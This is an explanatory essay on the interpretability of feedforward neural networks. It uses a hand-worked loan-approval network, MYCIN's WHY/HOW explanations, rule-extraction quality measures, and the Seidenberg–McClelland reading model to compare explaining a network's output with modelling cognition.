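# Why feedforward neural networks explain their outputs poorly, and the case for extracting rules from them

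## What does a feedforward network compute, and what would explain its output?

A feedforward neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers into an output, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision, by passing the numbers in one direction through successive layers of simple calculating units. A training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples, without anyone writing down rules for sorting the inputs. The outputs may well be accurate, but they come without reasons. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this an inherent defect of neural networks, because what a network has learned is concealed in a large number of connections. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to make up for this defect by rule extraction, which produces if-then statements from a trained network to describe how its outputs depend on its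 inputs. Whether these statements explain an output depends on what the network computes and what the person asking wants to know.

### Units, weights and training

A unit multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies an activation function to the sum. The simplest activation function is a step, which outputs 1 (the unit "fires") if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold often appears on the other side of the inequality as a bias, so a threshold of 7 becomes a bias of −7 and the unit fires when the sum plus the bias exceeds zero. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which an input layer holds the data, one or more hidden layers process it, with each unit taking its inputs from the layer before, and an output layer predicts a category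 or a real number, depending on the task.

Training sets the weights, usually by backpropagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented for networks with hidden units. Training starts from small random weights. A forward pass computes the outputs for each example, layer by layer. The total error is E = ½ Σ (y − t)², where y is an actual output, t is the desired one, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. A backward pass then applies the chain rule, from the output layer down, to find ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error changes with each weight w. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small positive number, and the cycle repeats. The paper's two demonstrations took 1,425 and 1,500 sweeps through the examples. Backpropagation doesn't work with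 a step function, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so trainable networks use functions such as the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1.

The error E depends only on the outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs count as equally good, even if one is harder to interpret. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to learn the relationships in two family trees. To get weights they could interpret, they had to shrink every weight by 0.2% after each change, so that only the useful weights stayed large.

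### One applicant, worked by hand

Suppose a lender records five facts about each loan applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: a (a steady job), b (savings), c (an earlier loan repaid in full), d (money still owed on another loan) and e (a guarantor). These are the inputs to a network in which two hidden units, h1 and h2, feed one output unit. All three are step units, and the lender approves the loan if the output unit fires. The weights are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy rather than learned in training.

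One applicant has a steady job and some savings, still owes money on her first loan, and has no guarantor. Her inputs are a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1, e = 0.

| Unit | Weighted sum | Fires if the sum exceeds | Sum for this applicant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4a + 4b + 4c + d | 7 | 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 9 | fires |
| h2 | 5d − 3e | 4 | 5 − 0 = 5 | fires |
| output | 5h1 − 5h2 | 3 | 5 − 5 = 0 | does not fire |

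The output is 0, and the lender refuses the loan. (With logistic units in place of steps, h1 would output about 0.88 and not 1, and the later sums would shift a little.)

The network is small enough that we can work out its output for every possible applicant. Each of a, b and c adds 4 to the sum at h1, and d adds 1. Any one of a, b and c gives at most 5, even with d, while any two give at least 8. So h1 fires exactly when at least two of a, b and c hold, regardless of d. At h2 the sum is 5 when d holds without e, 2 when both hold, and zero or less when d does not hold, so h2 fires only for applicants who owe money and have no guarantor. The output unit needs a sum above 3, which it reaches only when h1 fires and h2 does not. The whole network is therefore equivalent to one rule: approve if at least two of a, b and c hold, unless d holds without e. Four of the eight combinations of a, b and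 c meet the first condition, and three of the four combinations of d and e avoid the exception, so the network approves 12 of the 32 possible inputs.

That statement is a rule, which here means an if-then statement whose conditions concern the inputs and whose conclusion is an output. Its first part is an M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold (2 of 3 in this case). El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that M-of-N rules can always be rewritten as ordinary propositional rules, which combine yes/no conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

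Trained networks can sometimes be explained in the same way. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones reads the same in both directions, and then explained the solution from its weights. For each hidden unit, the weights on mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row gave a sum of zero. A negative bias then kept both hidden units off, and a positive bias turned the output unit on. On each side of the middle, the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-rows a different sum, so only its mirror image could cancel it. This explanation is complete, but training produced only the weights, and three people had to work out the explanation by studying a diagram of them. In larger networks, a single concept is commonly spread over many units (a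 distributed representation), which makes it much harder to explain the network from its weights.

### What an expert system would have printed

People first measured networks against the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that drew conclusions from if-then rules obtained from human specialists. The best documented is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infectious diseases. Its explanations started out as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule the program was currently trying, written in the programming language LISP. The group realised that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the question on the screen to a physician. In a 1973 essay, Gorry, at M.I.T., set a higher standard. His group had a program for acute kidney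 failure that made good decisions by decision analysis, a numerical technique, but he was still uneasy with it. He argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program, it had to give the reasons for its actions in terms a physician could understand, and lay out each step and fact so that the physician could correct it.

MYCIN recorded its reasoning during each consultation and used the record to explain itself. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this record a "history tree". Each node contains a goal, such as identifying an organism, and the questions and rules the program tried in pursuit of it, including whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. The program could translate any rule into English because all the rules used a library of only 60 building blocks, each with a template. If MYCIN asked whether an infection was acquired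 in hospital, a physician could type WHY to see the goal behind the question (finding the category of the organism), the facts already settled (such as a gram-negative stain and a rod shape), and the rule that the missing fact would complete. Typing WHY again moved one goal higher. Typing HOW showed what had settled a fact, which might be another rule or the physician's own earlier reply. If it was a reply, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

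A system of this kind could handle the loan with three rules.

1. If at least two of these hold (steady job, savings, earlier loan repaid), then the applicant is creditworthy.
2. If the applicant owes money on another loan and has no guarantor, then the applicant is overexposed.
3. If the applicant is creditworthy and is not overexposed, then approve the loan.

If the clerk typed WHY when the program asked about a guarantor, it would reply that the answer helps to determine whether the applicant is overexposed, that her other debt is already on record, and that rule 2 will apply if she has no guarantor. After the refusal, the clerk could ask why the program had not approved the loan. According to *Explanation*, a page of course notes on EMYCIN (the general-purpose version of MYCIN), a program can answer such "why not" questions by looking up the rules that could have reached the missing conclusion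 and reporting the first condition that failed. In MYCIN's phrasing, and with one HOW added, the printout would read roughly as follows.

> Rule 3 could have concluded: approve the loan. Clause 2 of rule 3, "the applicant is not overexposed", is false. I used rule 2 to conclude that the applicant is overexposed. In answer to question 4 you said that the applicant owes money on another loan. In answer to question 5 you said that the applicant has no guarantor.

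The three rules and the network agree on all 32 possible applicants. The network can also be traced as completely as MYCIN, by printing the sums 9, 5 and 0 with their thresholds. But a loan officer reading the rules can dispute rule 2, or notice that the clerk entered the wrong answer to question 5. The line "5 exceeds 4 at h2" gives her nothing to dispute until somebody works out that h2 stands for debt without a guarantor. In the expert system, whoever wrote the rules had already supplied the word "overexposed".

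### Four requests in one phrase

A request to explain an output can be a request for the steps of the computation. For a feedforward network, this is the easiest kind of explanation to give, and the table above shows those steps. An engineer who suspects a programming error may want only that.

The applicant herself would more likely want the reason for her own case, which is that she owes money on another loan and has no guarantor. These two facts are enough for a rejection because, with d = 1 and e = 0, the unit h2 fires and the output sum cannot rise above 0, whatever her answers about her job, savings and past loans. A decision can have more than one such reason. An applicant with no debts, a job, savings and a repaid loan would have been approved with any two of the last three, so there are three equally good reasons for the approval, and whoever explains it has to choose.

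A regulator would ask about the general policy, which covers everybody who might apply. Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997) make this distinction in *The truth is in there*, where they complain that networks can explain neither how they arrive at a specific decision nor the totality of the knowledge embedded in them. In the current terms, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues use, a local explanation concerns one input and a global explanation concerns the behaviour of the entire network. MYCIN provided both kinds. A physician could ask how it had identified a particular organism as *E. coli*, or how it decided in general that an organism might be *Pseudomonas*. It answered the general question by listing the relevant rules and the kinds of evidence that most of them used.

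MYCIN could not explain why its rules should be trusted. Clancey describes this problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. He built a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and was surprised by how little its explanations could help a student. For example, one rule advises against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display the rule and show where it had applied it, but the program did not contain the reason for the rule, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Clancey adds that physicians very often cannot justify the rules they believe and follow either, which suggests that the expert had not merely forgotten to enter the reasons.

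The same gap exists for rules extracted from networks. A perfect rule for the loan network shows that it rejects debtors without guarantors. Studying the weights cannot settle whether such people default more often, which requires repayment records, or whether refusing them is fair, which requires argument. Rule extraction can at best give the network's policy and the reasons for individual decisions.

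### Measures of a rule set

Even for those two purposes, an extracted rule set can be good or bad in several ways. Most researchers judge it by criteria that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle set out in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), and Zhou defines them in a computable form.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network. If f_N(x) is the network's output for x and f_R(x) is the rules' output, then fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]. The shorter rule "approve if at least two of a, b and c hold" differs from the loan network on 4 of the 32 inputs, so its fidelity is 28/32, or 87.5%, if every input counts equally. In practice researchers measure fidelity on a set of test examples, so the figure depends on which examples are in the set. If 40 of 100 test applicants had two of the merits, a debt and no guarantor, the same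 rule's fidelity would be 60%.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules, or the network, give the true answer h(x). For the rules, accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]. If repayment records showed that the network was wrong about only one of the 32 kinds of applicant, its exact rule would have an accuracy of 31/32 and a fidelity of 100%, because the rule would give the same wrong answer as the network.

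The framework of 1995 also includes consistency, which requires that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples alike.

Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rule set. Researchers usually estimate it by counting the rules and the conditions in each. The loan network's exact policy can be written as one M-of-N rule with an exception, with five conditions in total, or as six ordinary rules of three conditions each ("approve if a and b hold and d does not", "approve if a, b and e hold", and so on for the other pairs). Both versions have 100% fidelity.

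## Why do a network's weights and activations not explain its outputs?

An expert system stores its knowledge as explicit statements. Diederich (1992), in *Explanation and artificial neural networks*, pointed out that a neural network instead stores its knowledge in numerical weights throughout the network. He concluded that networks have "considerable difficulties" in generating explanations. He thought this mattered in practice because experience with expert systems had shown that users' acceptance depended on explanations.

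Tickle and colleagues described the lack of both local and global explanations as an impediment to the wider use of networks. They specified that networks lack an explanation "in a human-comprehensible form". Neither paper claims that explaining a network is impossible, and Diederich built a partial exception.

Explanatory power can also mean how much a model reveals about the process behind the data. In *The Explanatory Power of Artificial Neural Networks*, Verleysen (2002) imagines measuring the tide at one place on the coast every day for ten years. A model fitted to those measurements could predict the next two years well enough for a fisherman without reference to gravity, which governs the tides. Verleysen concludes that networks model observations and give no insight into the reality behind them. He also notes that a feedforward network with enough units can approximate practically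 any function. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the process, since the same kind of network could have fitted data from a very different process.

According to Verleysen, most people who work with networks do not see this as a major drawback, because they want predictions. Larger networks have raised the question again. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* opens with networks that forecast four weather variables worldwide from their earlier values and some background on topography and solar radiation. The inputs contain no laws of physics.

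Verleysen would object that we learn nothing from the loan network about why people default. Diederich would object that the applicant cannot learn from it why the lender refused her, even though every number in the calculation is available. This has several causes, most of which appear even in a network with two hidden units.

### Numbers in place of statements

The loan network consists of eight weights and three thresholds, and none of these numbers is a statement about loans that someone could dispute. Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, makes the point in terms of class boundaries, the lines that divide inputs with one answer from inputs with another. The weights determine where these boundaries run, but only implicitly.

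A weight does not even have a meaning of its own, because its effect depends on the rest of the network. For example, the weight of 1 from d (money still owed on another loan) to h1 never changes the lender's decision in the current network. But suppose the threshold at h1 were 4 instead of 7. An applicant with only a steady job and a guarantor in his favour would have a sum of 4 at h1, which does not exceed the threshold, so the lender would refuse him. If he also owed money on another loan, his sum would be 5, so h1 would fire. The guarantor would keep h2 off, and the lender would approve him because of his debt, even though the weight from d is still 1.

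### A trace without reasons

MYCIN's record of a consultation listed the rules it had tried and the conditions that had failed. A network's activations are also a complete record, but only of arithmetic, and they do not show which facts mattered to the output. In the example, h1 fired with a sum of 9, of which the applicant's job and savings supplied 8. Yet the lender would have refused her even if she had had neither, because of her debt and the missing guarantor. A printout of the sums would therefore give the most prominence to two facts that had no bearing on the refusal.

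Training does not provide reasons for the weights either. The people who wrote an expert system's rules can at least be asked why they chose them, but a learned weight is the total of hundreds or thousands of small adjustments, each made only because it lowered the error over the training examples.

### Facts that count only in combination

A scorecard gives each fact about an applicant a fixed number of points and approves every applicant whose total exceeds a cut-off. Four applicants are enough to prove that no scorecard, whatever its points and cut-off, can reproduce the loan network's decisions. That includes the scorecard obtained by multiplying the weights along each path, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 points for a steady job and (−3) × (−5) = 15 for a guarantor.

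| Applicant | Facts that hold | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|
| P | job, savings | approve |
| Q | job, repaid loan, debt, guarantor | approve |
| R | job, savings, repaid loan, debt | refuse |
| S | job, guarantor | refuse |

P and Q both have a job, and every other fact is true of exactly one of them. The same is true of R and S, so any scorecard gives the two pairs the same combined total. P and Q must each score above the cut-off, so their combined total must be more than twice the cut-off. R and S must each score at or below it, so their combined total must be at most twice the cut-off. Since the two totals are equal, no scorecard can meet both requirements.

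Debt and guarantor interact. A guarantor changes the decision only for someone who has a debt and at least two of the three merits, which is the case in 4 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four facts. Any single number for the importance of a guarantor has to average over all 16 combinations, and the average does not apply to any particular applicant. MYCIN's rules could state such an interaction directly by putting two conditions in one rule.

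### Concepts spread over many units

In the loan network, h2 stands for a single idea, debt without a guarantor. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a scheme with one unit for each entity a local representation. They grant that it is easy to understand, because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. In a distributed representation, no single unit represents a given concept, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

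Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, shows how this happens in the family-tree network he trained with Rumelhart and Williams. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and has to produce the right person or people. The input uses a local code, with one unit for each of the 24 people. The next layer has only six units, so it represents each person as a pattern of activity over all six.

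Hinton suggests describing such a unit by listing the people for whom it is active. The list divides the 24 people into those who activate the unit and those who do not. There are more than 16 million such divisions, and English has names for very few of them. Learning favours divisions that help with the task, and these may not have names. A unit can also be partly active, which complicates the description further.

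When a network represents people by similar patterns, a weight change that stores a fact about one of them also affects its outputs for the others. A more careful designer could not simply remove this effect as a defect, because it is how the network can correctly answer questions that were not in its training set, which is a large part of the reason for using one.

### Different weights, same decisions

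Many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, the loan network still computes the same function if h1 is replaced with a unit that fires when 4a + 4b + 4c + d is below 7, the output unit fires when −5h1 − 5h2 exceeds −2, and h2 stays the same.

| Applicant | Original output sum (must exceed 3) | New output sum (must exceed −2) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| two or more merits, h2 off | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 − 0 = 0 | approve |
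| two or more merits, h2 on | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | refuse |
| fewer than two merits, h2 off | 0 − 0 = 0 | −5 − 0 = −5 | refuse |
| fewer than two merits, h2 on | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 − 5 = −10 | refuse |

The new h1 is on exactly when the old one was off. Replacing h1 with 1 − h1 in the old condition, 5h1 − 5h2 > 3, gives the new condition, and all 32 decisions stay the same. But the signs of h1's input weights have reversed, and the new unit fires when −4a − 4b − 4c − d exceeds −7. A steady job now has a weight of −4, and an auditor who looked only at the input weights might accuse the lender of penalising people in work.

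Any hidden unit can be reversed in this way, and the units can also swap places without changing the outputs. For a layer of 12 hidden units, these changes alone give about two trillion networks with identical outputs. Some weights can also change on their own without affecting any decision. For example, the weight from d to h1 in the original network can take any value above −1 and up to 3, so even its sign carries no information.

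Weights may still help explain a network, just as we can learn what a program does by reading it even though programmers can write the same function in many ways. But each weight has to be read together with all the others it works with, and a good explanation of the lender's policy should be the same for both versions of the network. Unlike the list of weights, the rule with the exception for debtors without guarantors meets this requirement.

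### Diederich's exception

Diederich's own remedy was a different sort of network, the connectionist semantic network, in which the designer encodes relations explicitly and arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Suppose one unit stands for canaries, another for birds and a third for flying, with connections that stand for "is a kind of" and "can". If activity spreads from the canary unit through the bird unit to the flying unit, every intermediate state has a meaning. A program that reads off the active units and their connections can explain how the network reached its conclusion: a canary is a kind of bird, and birds can fly. Diederich described an explanation component that gave meaningful responses to a limited class of such "how" questions.

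Diederich's component could explain because a person had put the concepts in. Feedforward networks trained by backpropagation lack everything it relied on. Their connections have strengths but don't represent relations such as "is a kind of". Their hidden units have no names, because nobody assigned them a task and training gave them whatever role lowered the error. Usually every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so there is no short path to report.

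A compromise would be to start with named units and then train the network. Corbett-Clark notes that a later method of this type must assume the hidden units keep their meanings during training.

### Reading hidden units by hand

Someone can still try to name the units after training if nobody named them beforehand. Hinton did so by drawing the weights from the 24 people to the six units that encode them. Three of these units encoded features that nobody had supplied to the network. The first mainly distinguished the English family from the Italian one. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

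He was surprised that none of the six units encoded sex. This was probably because each of the 12 relationship words, such as "aunt" or "nephew", already fixes the sex of the person in the answer, which makes the first person's sex redundant. The weights also gave real insight into the separate group of six units that encode the relationship, where one unit did nothing but predict the sex of the answer.

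It also depended on favourable conditions. Hinton knew the two family trees, so he knew which features to look for. The English and Italian trees had the same shape, so he could draw the weights from each person in one tree directly above those from the corresponding person in the other. The network could reach negligible error in 573 sweeps through the examples, but he ran it for 1,500, with the steady shrinking of weights described earlier, to make the weights easier to interpret.

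Shrinking the weights was meant to make the network more readable, but it sometimes spread a concept over more units. The procedure penalises the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of half the size have a smaller sum of squares than one full weight, since (½w)² + (½w)² = ½w². As a result, some pairs of units developed nearly identical weights and shared what one unit could have done alone.

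The named units were not enough to explain the network's answers either. Hinton drew the weights into the 12 units nearest the inputs and gave a definite meaning to four of them. He did not individually interpret the 12 units in the central layer, which combine the person with the relationship. He then tested the network on four questions he had held back from training. It answered all four correctly when trained from one set of random starting weights, and three when trained from another. We could not tell from a list of features such as nationality and generation which question the second network got wrong, or why.

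Other early attempts also had mixed results. *Learning the hidden structure of speech* (1988) reports that networks trained to recognise speech developed their own representations, which sometimes, but not always, matched the investigators' existing categories. In the same year, Gorman and Sejnowski analysed the hidden units of a network that learned to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a similarly shaped rock. They related features of the signal to patterns in the weights between the inputs and the hidden units, but this fell short of a rule for telling cylinders from rocks.

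According to Corbett-Clark, Setiono later extracted eight rules for the sonar problem, in 1997, that were about as accurate as his network. The data consist of 208 echoes with 60 measurements each, and Setiono first had to divide the measurements into ranges and prune the network from 186 weights to 15. The eight rules therefore describe the pruned network. Researchers still search for features and circuits inside far larger networks, but the early studies suggest that naming some units is far from enough to explain an output.

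### Are networks explainable after all?

Everything so far assumes that a list of weights and activations is not itself an explanation. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) rejects that assumption. It argues that people who write about machine learning have ignored decades of work on explanation in the philosophy of science, and that networks are explainable on each of four well-known accounts.

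The deductive-nomological account, which goes back to Hempel and Oppenheim in the late 1940s, explains an event by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law or law-like statement. The inductive-statistical account covers cases where the premises only make the event probable, as when a mutated gene helps to explain why a patient has breast cancer. Salmon's causal-mechanical account explains an event by the causal processes and interactions that led to it, and the more recent new mechanist account explains it by the parts and activities that regularly produce it.

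Erasmus and colleagues apply all four accounts to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density and agreed with expert assessments in 77% of its test cases. A deductive explanation of one classification lists all the weights and connections and the numbers that encode the image. It adds the law-like premise that the network assigns an image to the most probable class, and the result follows. A statistical explanation of why the classifications tend to be accurate cites the training procedure and the data, including 41,479 training images. Under the remaining two accounts, an explanation describes how signals pass through the units and layers. By these standards, the sums 9, 5 and 0 with their thresholds are a good explanation of why the lender refused the applicant.

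On this view, size does not stop a deduction from being an explanation either. If a conclusion follows from a law and some observations, it still follows when someone replaces the law with a hundred more detailed ones that jointly entail it, though the longer deduction may be very hard to follow. Complexity can, however, destroy understanding, which requires both an explanation and a person able to grasp it. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. Erasmus and colleagues therefore hold that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is one between accuracy and understanding. Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as something one does to an explanation to make it more understandable. The rule extracted from the loan network would be an interpretation in this sense.

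Some philosophers would object that an explanation nobody understands is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the traditional accounts of explanation already let people pick whichever suits their purpose, and that their critics accept the same basic structure and only add to it. They also argue that separating explanation from understanding shows where the difficulty with complex networks lies. I find this last reply the most convincing, but it weakens the original claim less than it may seem to.

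Tickle and colleagues complained about the lack of explanations that people can understand, and Diederich was concerned with what users would accept. Neither denied that one can deduce an output from the weights. They used "explanation" to mean something close to what Erasmus and colleagues call "interpretation", so the disagreement is partly about words.

Even a very clever reader may find the network's arithmetic a poor explanation of its output. Philosophers have long worried about deductions with irrelevant premises, such as that some salt dissolved because somebody had hexed it and all hexed salt dissolves. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant additions make an explanation worse, but think it is still an explanation. They also say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way, but the loan network suggests that some of it is. Its arithmetic for the refused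 applicant includes her job, her savings and the idle weight from d to h1, none of which affected the result. The deduction does not show that her savings made no difference, though this is a fact about the network and is the same for the engineer and the applicant.

To find out, one has to ask what the output would have been if her savings had been different. Woodward's account of explanation is built on such questions. Erasmus and colleagues agree that it may help with relevance, but they reject it as a test of whether something is explainable, because it also requires explanations that are deeper or more satisfying. One could drop that requirement and keep the question about what would have happened.

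A network's weights determine every output and which facts each output depends on. Anyone can test these dependencies by changing an input and running the network again. For the loan network, 31 further runs cover every other possible applicant. With 60 yes/no inputs there would be about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than 36,000 years. There may be a faster way to work out the dependencies from the weights, but somebody has to find it. The weights therefore fail to explain the outputs in the sense that nobody can simply read the dependencies off them. This claim is narrower than "networks cannot be explained" but broader than "users find networks hard to understand".

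Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explanations offered for deep networks are often easy to interpret but have no fuller account behind them that is faithful to how the network computes its predictions. Erasmus and colleagues allow an interpretation to be approximate, using a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's. The shorter rule for the loan network, "approve if at least two of a, b and c hold", is approximate in this way. It can't explain why the applicant with a job and savings was refused, because under that rule her loan would have been approved.

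## How does modelling human cognition with a network differ from explaining an output to a user?

So far this report has discussed explaining a network's own output, such as the refusal of a loan. Psychologists also use neural networks to explain how people perform mental tasks, such as reading a word aloud. A network used this way is called a connectionist model. The complaint that networks lack explanatory power may refer to either kind of explanation, and a network can do well at one and badly at the other.

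| | Modelling cognition | Explaining an output |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | How people behave, such as why readers are slower with some words | What this system did, such as refusing one applicant |
| Who asks | A psychologist or another scientist | An applicant, a loan officer or a regulator |
| What counts as success | The network performs as people do, with the same delays and mistakes | The account is faithful to the network, and the person who asked can follow it |
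| What does the explaining | The network together with the modeller's theory | A separate statement about the network, such as a rule |

The two tasks can have conflicting standards of success. If tired loan officers overlook the guarantor in one file out of ten, a psychologist modelling them wants a network that overlooks guarantors about as often. A lender would call the same behaviour a fault, and would have to mention it to any applicant whose case it decided. The psychologist also uses the network to help explain how loan officers decide, whereas the applicant needs an explanation of the network's own decision.

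### A network that reads aloud

English spelling is a good test for a connectionist model because it is only partly regular. Most words in -AVE rhyme with GAVE, but HAVE does not. Many earlier accounts of reading therefore used two mechanisms: pronunciation rules for regular and invented words, and a mental dictionary for the exceptions. *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming* (Seidenberg and McClelland, 1989) replaced both with one network that contains no pronunciation rules or entries for individual words.

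The network has 400 input units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 output units for sound. It treats a word as a set of overlapping triples, so MAKE becomes _MA, MAK, AKE and KE_, where _ marks the edge of the word. An unordered list of letters could not distinguish BAT from TAB. Each input unit has three lists of ten characters, drawn largely at random, for the first, middle and last places in a triple. The unit turns on if the word contains any of the 1,000 triples that these lists allow, and each triple turns on about 20 units. Each output unit stands for a sequence of three phonetic features, such as a vowel, a fricative and a stop, which occurs in both POST and SOFT. There are 400 × 200 + 200 × 460 = 172,000 weights between spelling and sound.

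The hidden units also send activity back to the spelling units, so the network is not purely feedforward. The model uses this feedback for a different task, judging whether a string of letters is a familiar word. But the program computes everything in a single sweep, and the returning activity never affects the sounds, so the path from spelling to pronunciation is feedforward.

Seidenberg and McClelland trained the network by backpropagation on 2,897 one-syllable words, in 250 passes. The chance that a word came up in a given pass rose with the logarithm of its frequency in print. THE came up about ten times as often as RAKE, although it is more than 69,000 times as common. They used the logarithm partly to save computing time, since the real frequencies would have required some five million training trials instead of 150,000. It was also a little closer to the experience of children, who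 begin with a narrower range of words.

The network outputs numbers, not speech, so someone has to decide which pronunciation they represent. Each candidate pronunciation gets an error score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the actual outputs and the outputs that pronunciation requires, much as in training. The candidate with the lowest score is taken as the network's pronunciation. The score for the correct pronunciation also serves as an estimate of the time a person needs to name the word, on the assumption that a clear pattern lets the speech system start sooner. In most of the comparisons with people, the naming time in milliseconds was about ten times the error score plus a constant of 500 to 600, which varied between experiments.

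### The match with human readers

After training, the network's output was closer to some other pronunciation than to the target for 77 of the 2,897 words. In 14 of these cases, the experimenters had entered the wrong target. For example, they had trained the network to end JAYS with an S sound, but it produced the correct Z, as in DAYS. Another 14 were regularisations, in which the network pronounced a rare, irregular word as its spelling would suggest, such as PLAID as "played". Children learning to read and some people with brain injuries make the same kind of error, so a psychologist can count these errors in the model's favour, but they are still mistakes to a user who wants PLAID read aloud.

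Reading times were a more demanding test. In an experiment Seidenberg published in 1985, students took an average of 540 milliseconds to start naming common regular words such as NINE and 541 for common exceptions such as LOSE. With rarer words, they averaged 556 for regular ones such as MODE and 583 for exceptions such as DEAF. Irregularity slowed the students only when a word was rare, and the network showed the same pattern. Across 14 comparisons from eight experiments, the size of the exception effect in people correlated at 0.915 with its size in the network.

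Seidenberg and McClelland attribute the whole pattern to how training changes the weights. Each trial on a word adjusts the weights to improve the network's output for that word, and trials on similarly spelled words that are pronounced alike adjust them in much the same direction. Common words appear often enough to be learned from their own trials. Rare words depend more on training on similar words, which helps if the rare word is regular and interferes if it is an exception. The network's fit to reading times is impressive because it was trained only on spellings and pronunciations, not on reading times.

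The model also made a risky prediction that contradicted a rival account by Brown. In Brown's account, the time taken to read a word depends on how many words share both its ending and the pronunciation of that ending, and words with the same ending but a different pronunciation do not interfere. Seidenberg, McRae and Jared compared 40 pairs of words that were matched on Brown's measure but differed in whether they had such inconsistent neighbours. The network's average error score was 4.48 for the consistent words and 5.63 for the inconsistent ones. Brown's account predicted no difference in reading time, but 25 students were 13 milliseconds slower on the inconsistent words.

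The model covers only a limited part of reading. It handles only single syllables, so it does not assign stress, and it does not represent meaning or the movements of speech. Besner and colleagues reported in 1990 that it was much worse than people at pronouncing invented words such as JINJE. Later models largely fixed this by coding sounds differently, which suggests that the problem was the coding and that a single mechanism could still produce the pronunciations.

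### Why one word came out wrong

Suppose a teacher puts the network into a program for pupils. A pupil types GEL, the program pronounces it with the hard G of GET, and the teacher wants to know why.

The correlation of 0.915 does not explain the network's error in GEL, because it compares averages over groups of words. The account of practice and neighbours attributes the error to other words in which G is hard, but it does not identify what separates GEL from GEM, as an explanation of the error would have to. The network also gave GIN and GIST a hard G, yet it pronounced GEM and GENE correctly.

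Seidenberg and McClelland came closer to the teacher's question when they examined PINT, which the network pronounced correctly although it does not rhyme with MINT. They picked a hidden unit that was active for PINT but not for LINT, MINT or SAID, and held it at zero. The error score for the correct pronunciation rose from 6.64 to 12.78, and the score for the version that rhymes with MINT fell from 34.6 to 25.4. The unit therefore contributes to the irregular vowel, but the correct pronunciation still had the lower error score without it, so the unit's activity cannot be the reason the network pronounced PINT correctly. They found other units that affected the word in other ways, and concluded that no single unit encodes the pronunciation.

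Another test measured how further training changed the trained network's error score for TINT, which started at 8.92. Ten extra trials on MINT lowered the score slightly, ten on PINT raised it, and ten on TINT itself lowered it to 2.50. A similar test on GEL might show which training words had led the network to mispronounce its G. The teacher could then, for instance, add more words with a soft G to the training set.

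Both tests change something and observe the effect on one output, so they go beyond measuring how well the network matches readers. A good answer for the teacher could also be useless to a psychologist. For example, the network might make the error because the lists that the program drew at random happen to make GEL and GET switch on many of the same input units. This would explain the error but nothing about readers, who have no such lists. Another draw might move the error to a different word without changing the averages that the psychologist cares about.

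### Does the model explain reading to a scientist?

The psychologist may not have an explanation either, though this is disputed. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help people to develop theories. The reading network does differ from a weather simulation, which runs equations that meteorologists wrote down beforehand. Nobody wrote down the network's 172,000 weights before training, and its makers had to study them afterwards as they would a natural object. But part of the theory existed before training, namely the claim that a single mechanism could learn regular words, exceptions and invented words from examples. The program simulated that claim, so McCloskey's verdict seems right about the weights but too harsh about the model as a whole.

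In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, first published in 1998, Green compared the units of a network with the unobservable entities in an ordinary theory, each of which has a particular job. Mendel could not see genes, but each gene in his theory accounted for a trait. Similarly, a program that models grammar may contain a rule for attaching nouns to noun phrases, and its programmer can explain the rule by saying what goes wrong without it. But a network would probably run just as well without its unit 123. Green imagines a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict which uprisings became revolutions. The network predicts very well, but the historian has learned very little about revolutions and has no grounds to conclude that they involve 72 factors.

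*Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (Green, 2001) describes one of Green's own networks, which learned 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic and then performed the remaining 20% correctly without further training. Even so, Green could not describe its hidden units in logical terms.

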